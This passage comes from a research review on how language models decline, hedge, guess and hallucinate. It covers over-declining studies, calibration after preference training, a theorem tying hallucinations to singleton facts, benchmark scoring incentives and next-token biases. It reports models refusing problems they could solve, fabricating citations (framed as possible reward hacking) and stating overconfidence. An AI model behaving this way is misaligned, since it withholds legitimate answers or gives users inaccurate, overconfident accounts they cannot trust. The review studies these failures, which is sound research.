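With the extra option, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems on average, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any dataset.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate changed only slightly, by at most 6.2 points. One response included the explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. They conclude that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of declining and reproduce it even on questions they can solve.

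To find out how many they could solve, the researchers took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed the option. The models then got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy p on true-or-false problems is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1.

For p = 66.1%, k is about 32%. On this estimate, the models could solve roughly a third of the problems they had declined, or 11% of all problems. They would have been guessing on the other two-thirds, so it was reasonable to decline them.

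By the same formula, an accuracy of 79.4% corresponds to knowing about 59% of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that declined exactly the problems it would have guessed on would score about 59%, almost exactly what the three models scored. The formula is crude because a model can be partly sure of an answer. Even so, most of the fall in accuracy could come from losing lucky guesses, and the 34.5% rate overstates how much of the declining was excessive.

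"Unknown" also probably did not always mean that the model could not answer. In these logic datasets, it is the correct label when the premises do not settle the conclusion. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Some of these responses may be wrong answers to the logic problem. On problems that the premises left open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. If a test had equal numbers of open and settled problems, those rates would give a precision of about 71%, well below the figures from AbstentionBench.

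The effect of the question format is harder to explain away. Without an "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4 nano got only 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, so it had good reason to decline many of them. When the option was available, it chose "Unknown" for 5.6% of the LogiQA problems, compared with 69.4% on FLD.

Ling and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, the tuned versions were more accurate but also chose "Unknown" more often on problems with a definite answer. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra declining. In the two larger models (26 and 31 billion parameters), the difference in declining nearly disappeared, because the tuned versions declined less and the base versions declined more. In Olmo 3 7B, another open model, offering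 "Unknown" as an option raised its probability most in the instruction-tuned version.

The researchers' explanation is that training examples don't distinguish between declining because a question has no answer and declining because it is too hard. Both kinds of response end in the same words, so a model may learn only that declining is acceptable when a problem looks difficult. They did not test this by changing the training data.

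### Tracing declining to single training examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did change the training data. They instruction-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to identify the examples responsible for declining. For this they used influence functions, which estimate how a slight change in the weight of one training example would alter the finished model:

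I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here z is a training example, θ is the model's weights, and L is the training loss on that example. H describes the curvature of the overall loss. The function f is the average log-probability the model assigns to declining responses on 300 unanswerable questions. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight in training will make the model decline more.

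In one example with a positive score, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is that a fictional character has none to provide. In another, with a negative score, the prompt is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

The researchers selected 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking, changed those examples, and retrained the models. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did no better. Rewriting the responses worked much more reliably. Recall on unanswerable questions rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they answered. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting randomly selected examples.

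A model's readiness to decline therefore does not seem to depend on a few examples that a developer could find and remove, possibly because many other examples teach similar habits. Deleting a few would then have little effect, while rewriting them would train the model towards the opposite behavior. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the kinds Luo and colleagues had used for the selection, and much smaller for subjective questions and those with underspecified context. This fits the uneven results for Tülu, where progress on some kinds of unanswerable question did not carry over to others.

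### Calibration before and after preference training

A model can also hedge, and hedging helps a reader only if the doubt it expresses matches the risk of error. Researchers often measure this match by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

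where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, its error is 0.30.

The best-known case of post-training harming calibration is GPT-4, which OpenAI described in a 2023 technical report. The base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were a good guide to its accuracy, but post-training made them less reliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites it for the idea that RLHF "collapses" a model's output distribution, concentrating probability on fewer responses.

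Open models show the same pattern, though its size varies between tests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 4B's calibration error on a difficult multiple-choice test was 0.02 before tuning and 0.64 after. The tuned model got about 30% of the questions right, so its average confidence must have been around 94%. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a smaller average increase of 13.1 points across six pairs of base and tuned models. Putting the questions in a chat template added another 2.7 points.

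Studies that compare training stages trace poor calibration mainly to preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. The paper attributes this to the loss functions. Pretraining and instruction tuning use cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies in the data. DPO's loss lacks this property because it rewards the model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

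Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four series of open models, including Tülu 3 8B. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 9.3 points between instruction tuning and preference training.

A model that is poorly calibrated after preference training may still have some information about its own errors. Moon mentions a 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. Changing the temperature spreads probabilities out or concentrates them without changing their order. If one adjustment for all questions repairs the calibration, the model must still have been ranking its answers sensibly.

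### Raters' dislike of doubt

Preference training could also discourage hedging directly, through the human judgements it uses. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and human preference datasets. They identified RLHF as a key source of overconfident language and found that annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on such judgements will tend to reproduce the bias.

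The same researchers gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2-chat. Given only the question, the models expressed a degree of certainty in at most 5% of their answers. When prompted to express certainty or doubt, they used phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than phrases such as "I'm not sure". Only 53% of the answers with a phrase of certainty were right, compared with 32% of those with a phrase of doubt, so the wording was some guide to accuracy but not a reliable one.

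Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up, based only on its opening words. About 90% relied on answers that began by expressing certainty, and almost as many relied on plain statements. When an answer began by expressing doubt, about 90% chose to look it up. People therefore read the absence of a hedge as confidence, so a model that stops hedging loses its main way of prompting them to check. The sample was small and the questions were all about capital cities, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

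### Stated confidence in recent models

In newer work, researchers usually ask models to state their confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Results for leading models vary widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on a much harder task, naming the author of an anonymous text.

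| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions with easily found evidence, answers at 90% confidence or more | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was only 3 points overconfident on a task it usually failed, so a recent post-trained model can report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The Claude models were underconfident. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

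A model's average stated confidence can match its accuracy even if it is no more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) also measured how well stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers on maths problems, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.69, GPT-5 mini 0.64 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.58. These are smaller or cheaper models, and their stated confidence would give a user little help in finding the wrong answers.

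*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model of a generation was consistently better calibrated and that more reasoning generally helped, at least within the GPT-5 family. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study, which included models from the older Gemini 2.5 generation. On unknowable questions, strong models tended to report 25%, the floor that stood for "I don't know", although their guesses were right more often than that.

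None of these measurements compares a leading model with its base version, because developers rarely release base versions of leading models. The measurements show that post-training does not inevitably make models overconfident, but they can't be used to tell which part of the training prevented overconfidence.

### Why newer models give different results

Post-training sharply reduced avoidance in the comparison of thirty-two models but usually increased declining on AbstentionBench. The difference is probably due mainly to the questions. The older study used sums, anagrams and other tasks that had answers, so a model could decline appropriately only by detecting that a task was beyond its ability. Most of AbstentionBench's questions contain a visible clue, such as a false premise or a missing number, and a model can learn to respond to the clue without being able to detect its own limits.

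Tülu 3 8B's gains on unanswerable questions evidently did not extend to ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Moon gave the model's three post-training checkpoints 1,000 short-answer factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. They declined only 5% to 6% of the questions. When the study's twelve checkpoints had to answer every question, they got just 35% to 61% right, so Tülu should have declined far more.

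The two studies also score responses differently. The older study counted the base models' non-conforming output as avoidance, while AbstentionBench gives post-trained models credit for hedges and requests for clarification.

Training data has also changed. Tülu's instruction data included requests that a model should question or turn down, whereas the data for BLOOMz, an older model, consisted of ordinary tasks. Results from newer recipes still vary a great deal. Under the same 75% instruction, the OLMo 3 7B checkpoints declined 48% to 70% of Moon's factual questions.

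Even frequent declining may depend more on the prompt than on what a model knows. Moon added one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and the average rate of declining rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the required chance of being right was raised from 50% to 90%, though the higher requirement should have made the models decline more often.

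## Why next-token training produces guesses and scoring preserves them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models guess. The researchers prove that a base model that fits its training text well will make errors about facts it cannot infer, even if the text contains no errors. They argue that guessing survives post-training because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining. *Nature* published the article after a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

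### A birthday missing from the training text

In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Training text may state Einstein's birthday thousands of times, a local official's once, in an obituary, and another person's never. A base model can't infer a missing date from patterns in the rest of the text, but it has learned that a day and a month follow the words "was born on". It therefore spreads its probability over the 365 possible dates, and the program that generates text picks one. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that recur throughout the text, and large models rarely misspell words.

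A proof that models must make such errors has to account for a model that always outputs "I don't know" and one that only repeats sentences from an error-free text. Neither makes errors, but both are poor models of language, and the proof depends on measuring one particular way a model can be poor.

### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or not. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The training text contains only statements from V, and p(x) is the probability of statement x in that text. The model generates x with probability q(x), so its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E.

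In the classification test, half of the statements come from the training distribution p, and the other half are drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and to label it an error otherwise. If m is the share of test statements that this rule mislabels, then

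err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has probability 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the rule labels them all errors. It misclassifies only the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

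The factor of 2 comes from adding up two kinds of classification mistake:

1. The rule may label a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. To be above the threshold, it must have a probability greater than 1/|E| of being generated. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to m.
2. The rule may label a valid statement an error. Suppose that the statements at or below the threshold have a total probability of b in the training text. All of them are valid there, and they make up half of the test, so they add b/2 to m. The model gives the whole group below the threshold, valid and false, a probability of at least b − δ. The valid ones can account for no more than |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability must belong to false statements.

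A model that generates only valid statements must implicitly distinguish them from false ones. If it can't, m is near 1/2 and its error rate is near 100%. Models can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, so for spelling m is near 0 and the theorem implies no minimum error rate. The proof doesn't depend on tokens or on the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, so the result applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text.

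The same reduction covers errors caused by a model's limited design. The researchers' example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

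### What calibration contributes

The bound sets a high minimum error rate only when δ is small. Suppose the statements above the threshold have a total probability of 70% in the training text and 60% in the model, so δ is 0.10. Slightly raising the model's probabilities for all of these statements, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the training loss. The researchers show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss under this kind of adjustment, so δ is zero once training has minimized the loss.

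The bound does not constrain the model that always outputs "I don't know" because its δ is large. If the training text always gives a date, the model puts 100% of its probability on a response that never occurs in the text. Then δ is 1, and the bound falls below zero.

This is a weak form of calibration, because a model that gives every possible statement the same probability satisfies it without having learned anything. It also differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A post-trained model could decline every birthday question it would get wrong and report its confidence accurately, yet have a large δ because it declines more often than people do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense, but a poorly calibrated model can still hallucinate. The overconfidence that other researchers measured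 after preference training is also a departure from the training distribution, but it does not reduce wrong answers.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a base model will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues consider a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples then satisfies

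err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here K is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by N. If s is 20%, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The researchers describe this as 20% of birthday facts appearing once, but the formula divides by the number of mentions, not the number of distinct facts. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about the same 50 celebrities and one each about 200 other people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once.

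The model could memorize all 200 of those dates, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. They matter because their share of the mentions can be used to estimate how often new people will come up. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next item in a random sample will be new is approximately the share of items so far that have occurred only once. If 20% of the mentions are of people who have come up only once, about 20% of future mentions will be of people who have not come up at all, and the model has no information about their birthdays.

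The correction terms matter for smaller datasets. At a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate with 10,000 examples, because the term containing N is about 0.9. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

Kalai and colleagues simplify real training by assuming that the text is free of errors, each fact has only one wording, and users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. They expect errors to be more common when these conditions fail. They also assume that facts are completely random, which could overstate the error rate because many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model may be able to guess a stranger's birth year from their career, even though it can't work out their birthday.

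The singleton rate also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Paper titles should seldom appear only once, because authors list them on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they show that a model may get a fact wrong even if it appeared several times in the training data.

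### Criticism and tests of the bound

The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Vempala analysed statements without questions and did not allow for "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error term in one version of the original bound grows with the size of the training text. Once the text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, that version no longer guarantees any errors, though errors may still occur. *Innovation* separates whether a model must hallucinate at all from how often it does, and strengthens the original result on whether it must.

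In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier bound. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once by changing how often facts were repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was smaller than the share of once-seen facts alone would imply, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

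The same relationship held when Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older and much smaller model families, on invented biographies. The coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that they treated the bound as a qualitative guide. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect but don't establish a figure such as 20% for a large commercial model. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tested, were the two reviewers named with the published version.

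Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated on purpose, by repeating a small part of the training data. Giving 5% of the examples ten times their usual weight late in training cut false statements from the smallest T5 model by about 40%. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, though early repetition reduced their errors by 8% to 10%. Poor calibration therefore lowers the minimum error rate, but a model's actual error rate can stay above that minimum.

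The models had not learned to decline, either. When generating freely, the T5 model more often kept to facts it had learned well. But its accuracy hardly changed when it was asked to complete a particular person's details, so the method would do little for a user who asks about an obscure birthday.

### Why examples of "I don't know" are not enough

Adding many admissions of ignorance to the training text would not necessarily solve the problem, because the theorem holds even when "I don't know" counts as a valid response, whatever share of the training data it makes up.

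Suppose that 30% of the responses to birthday questions in the training text are "I don't know" and 70% are correct dates. When asked about an unfamiliar person, a calibrated model declines 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% of its answers over the 365 dates. The supplement to the *Nature* article constructs such a model, with δ equal to zero, and proves that its error rate is close to the minimum.

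The loss function explains why training doesn't push the model to decline more. With the proportions above, its average loss on such questions is

−0.3 ln(0.3) − 0.7 ln(0.7/365) ≈ 4.7.

If it instead declined 99% of the time and spread 1% over the dates, the loss would be

−0.3 ln(0.99) − 0.7 ln(0.01/365) ≈ 7.4.

The cautious model makes far fewer errors but has a higher loss, because 70% of the people who wrote the training text did know the date. Admissions of ignorance in that text reflect what the writers knew, not what the model can answer correctly. Examples chosen to match a particular model's gaps could teach it to admit ignorance where it lacks the answer, but that is a task for post-training.

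### From proof to argument

The inequality also holds for post-trained models, but it no longer sets a high minimum error rate, because post-training doesn't have to keep δ small. The preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its example of a system that never hallucinates has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies.

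The claim about post-training rests on a different kind of argument, about how developers choose what to build. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) says that pretraining "provably" encourages hallucination, but he uses "we suggest" for his point about how post-training should penalize errors. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), likewise states that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations, though most encourage guessing.

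### When guessing pays

Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. A model with a probability c of being right has an expected score of

c − (1 − c)L

if it answers. This is greater than 0 only if c is greater than t = L/(1 + L), the threshold above which answering pays. The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
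|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Decline |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, as long as responses score only 1 or 0 and declining scores 0. An examiner can discourage guessing by penalizing errors or, equivalently, by giving no points for an error and partial credit for declining. If declining earns 0.75 points, a model that is 60% sure should decline, because answering would earn an average of only 0.6.

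Some entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, including the Indian JEE and, in the past, the American SAT, but language models mostly face tests that don't. The researchers examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair works. The tenth, WildBench, uses other models to grade responses to real users' requests. Under its grading instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair response containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

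The survey shows how common this scoring is, but the incentive to guess matters more in some tests than in others. IFEval, another of the nine, includes tasks such as writing a summary without commas, which models seldom fail for lack of knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence models because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. A method that reduces wrong answers but also lowers accuracy is less likely to be adopted. Scoring affects the model more directly in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. If the checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, training can reinforce a lucky guess but never an admission of ignorance. Some developers have tried changing the reward to give credit for declining.

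Scoring can't be the only cause, since the BLOOMz models avoided fewer questions after instruction tuning alone.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Two OpenAI models show how scoring by accuracy can favour a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran the test without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess.

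| Model and instructions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 63.2% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 2.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 1.5% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.3% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The wrong-answer share, which leaves out correct answers, was 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. Even a very small penalty would reverse their ranking. The two scores are equal when

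16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L,

which gives L ≈ 0.08. OpenAI's summary reports an earlier test with a similar pattern, in which the newer model declined 52% of the questions and the older one 1%.

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. By that measure, GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, unlike the models that declined logic problems they could solve.

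The comparison also weakens the strongest version of the incentives argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on this test than its predecessor, so a developer can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. The two models differ in many ways besides how they were scored, so the experiment does not show what made the newer one more cautious.

### Telling models how wrong answers count

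Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the scoring out. In February 2026, they used SimpleQA to find out which kind of rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and declined otherwise.

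The table shows each model's results without the consistency check, then with it. Scores are averages per question, and the percentages of wrong answers follow from the two closed-rubric scores.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | Wrong answers, closed rubric | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
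| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check reduced wrong answers by 10 to 32 points but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With an open rubric, the check improved every score in the table and also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

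Two separate changes produced this reversal. Counting errors against the models was enough to favour the check at L = 1, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. At L = 0 with an open rubric, the researchers instructed the model never to decline, so they used a different check in which it chose the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from a second attempt, not from declining. The open rubric lets a system guess when a test rewards guessing and decline when it doesn't, so caution no longer has to lower its accuracy score.

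Even without the check, stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. At L = 1, all four scored higher when they knew the rule, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, they also declined more often as the stated threshold rose. The smaller open models that Moon tested had hardly responded to such thresholds.

The four models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

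The researchers call the experiment stylized. They used default settings, one set of questions and a check that needs extra computation. The experiment shows which method would score best under a given rule, but no one retrained a model under the new rule. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could learn to perfectly follow rubrics stated in the prompt and still guess whenever a prompt contains none.

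### Is the incentive or the model to blame?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the emphasis on incentives. It argues that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, so better scoring can change how the problem appears but not remove its cause. It recommends adding a component called a Licensing Oracle, which the same authors introduced in an earlier paper.

The results for GPT-5-mini count against part of this objection. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when only its instructions changed, so the transformer design alone does not determine how often a model guesses. But the negative scores at high penalties show that telling current models about the incentive is not enough. Neither result shows how far training under different scoring could reduce errors.

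In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate incentives from lack of knowledge as causes of fake citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to represent. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who doesn't check it, so preference training could reward a model for inventing references. Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints from three series of open models on 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine. One third called for well-known sources, one third for obscure but real ones, and one third for sources that did not exist.

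Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

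Rewards could explain these results, but so could a simpler difference: post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they supply citations when asked, whether or not they know any. A base model that ignores the request has less opportunity to invent a source. Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting the data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not, even with three more checkpoints. The study concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

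## When the likelier text beats the correct answer

A model that invents a birthday or a court case is missing a fact. Models also make mistakes on tasks where the question contains everything needed to answer it, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a message by a stated rule. The completion tendency can explain many of these mistakes, because the wrong answer is often more likely text than the right one.

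*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) looks for this pattern in five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Autoregression means next-token prediction, and the "embers" are its traces in models that people use for other tasks. The GPT-4 results first appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*.

### Decoding likely and unlikely sentences

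A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The most common version online, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places, and people use it in forums to hide puzzle hints. To decode "Fgnl urer!", a reader moves each letter back 13 places, continuing from Z after A.

| Coded letter | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
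| 13 places back | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |

The message is "Stay here!" The procedure is the same for any text, whether or not it makes sense.

McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher and the instructions the same and varied how likely the decoded sentence was. Their high-probability set was 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. For the medium set, they used another language model to replace some words in those sentences with less likely ones that fit the grammar and had the same number of letters and tokens. For the low-probability set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place.

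| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of high-probability sentences but only 13% of low-probability ones. It showed the same pattern on other tasks with a single correct answer.

| Task | GPT-4, likely answers | GPT-4, unlikely answers |
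|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

### How a likely answer wins

The researchers explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. When a model decodes a message, the probability of each possible output is proportional to the product of two terms:

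P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

P(input | output) is the probability of the coded message if that output is correct, and P(output) is the probability of the output as ordinary text. For a cipher, P(input | output) should be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact. If its estimate of P(input | output) is slightly above 0 for a wrong sentence, a high P(output) can make that sentence score higher than the correct one.

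In one test, the correct output was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose a model estimates the probability of the coded word as 0.90 if the answer is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying gives a ratio of 0.90 to 2.00, so "changed" gets 69% of the probability. This calculation describes the problem a model has to solve, and the researchers do not claim that models carry it out internally.

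The sentence about names was one of a set in which McCoy and colleagues replaced one word with a similar but unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct one. They changed a bridge "of their owl" to "of their own", and "otters" to "others".

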